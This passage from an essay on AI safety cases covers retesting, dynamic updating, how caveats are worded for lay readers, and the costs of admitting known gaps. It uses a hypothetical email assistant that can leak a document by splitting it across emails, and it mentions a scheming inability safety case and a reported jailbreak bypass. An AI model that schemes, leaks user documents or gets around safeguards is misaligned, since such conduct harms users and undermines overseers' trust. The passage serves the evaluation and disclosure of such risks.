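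AI companies already schedule some retesting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for repeating evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. But a schedule alone can leave a claim in force after it has stopped being true. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical capability level that the threshold is meant to signal. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the safety case needs a model to lack, because those abilities make the model more useful. The reviewers therefore want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

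For Clerk, the triggers for a new review might be a new model or filter, a new type of attachment, a successful attack on a similar product, or any leak, however small.

#### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is one that its owner keeps updating as the system, its use and the evidence change. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that research was still needed on when and how to update a safety case after deployment. For Feakins and colleagues, the definition includes an argument that runs from development through post-deployment.

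Software can do some of the updating by monitoring the system and flagging the claims that a change affects. Gohar and colleagues point out that people must specify the triggers in advance and that such tools don't handle changes in context. A monitor would detect that Clerk had a new filter, but probably not that a customer's legal department had started using Clerk for court papers. An expiry date helps because it makes somebody recheck the claim even when the software has flagged nothing.

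People also forget why they made a decision, or leave the company. Gohar and colleagues' cards record these reasons. The researchers recommend trying the cards first on dynamic cases in which one team builds the system and another maintains it.

### Qualified claims and lay readers

A claim with a dozen conditions may be accurate and still mislead most readers, because some will skip the conditions and others will take the length as a sign of thoroughness. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal website, argues that AI companies compress their evidence into scorecards and summaries with short caveats, while outsiders cannot see much of the underlying evidence. This is one writer's reading of the documents, but journalists do drop qualifiers. Quartz's report on Fable 5 left one out, although Anthropic had already dropped it.

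It is better to state the most important gap first, in plain words, than to remove the conditions, because a claim without them would mislead readers. Clerk's customers need to read "Clerk can leak a document by splitting it across several emails" before they read about source code and 120 hours. The developer can put the remaining conditions in a linked document.

It can also test the wording by showing the claim to twenty customers and asking what Clerk might still do wrong. If most of them don't mention split documents, the claim needs rewriting. This test would reveal more than another round of editing by the people who wrote the claim.

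### The cost of admitting gaps

Developers may also fear that regulators, customers or courts will punish them for admitting gaps. After DeepMind published its safety case, external reviewers published a long list of its faults, which DeepMind would have avoided by publishing nothing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* acknowledges that such criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. Customers may also prefer a product with fewer known gaps, even if its developer only looked less hard for them. In court, a list of known gaps could help show that the developer knew about a danger.

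Developers still have some reasons to disclose weaknesses. The US government restricted Fable 5 after outside researchers reported a bypass, so silence about the model's weaknesses would not have prevented the order. Admitting at launch that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent didn't protect Anthropic either. The Nimrod's manufacturers handed over their safety case as complete, and the official review later exposed the open risks and publicly criticised the manufacturers. In a lawsuit, omitting from a claim a gap that the developer had recorded internally could look worse than the gap itself.

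This evidence is weak because a gap that a company hid successfully would not appear in the record. A company that admits more than its rivals may well lose sales to them.

Some practices could reduce the penalty. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers write safety cases in a no-blame culture and name the organisation, not individual employees, as the author. Where details are sensitive, they want the developer to state that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Neither practice removes the advantage of a rival that stays silent. A regulator or a large customer could do more to reduce that advantage by requiring every developer to list its known gaps and describe how it searched for them. A short list would then no longer seem reassuring if the company had barely looked.
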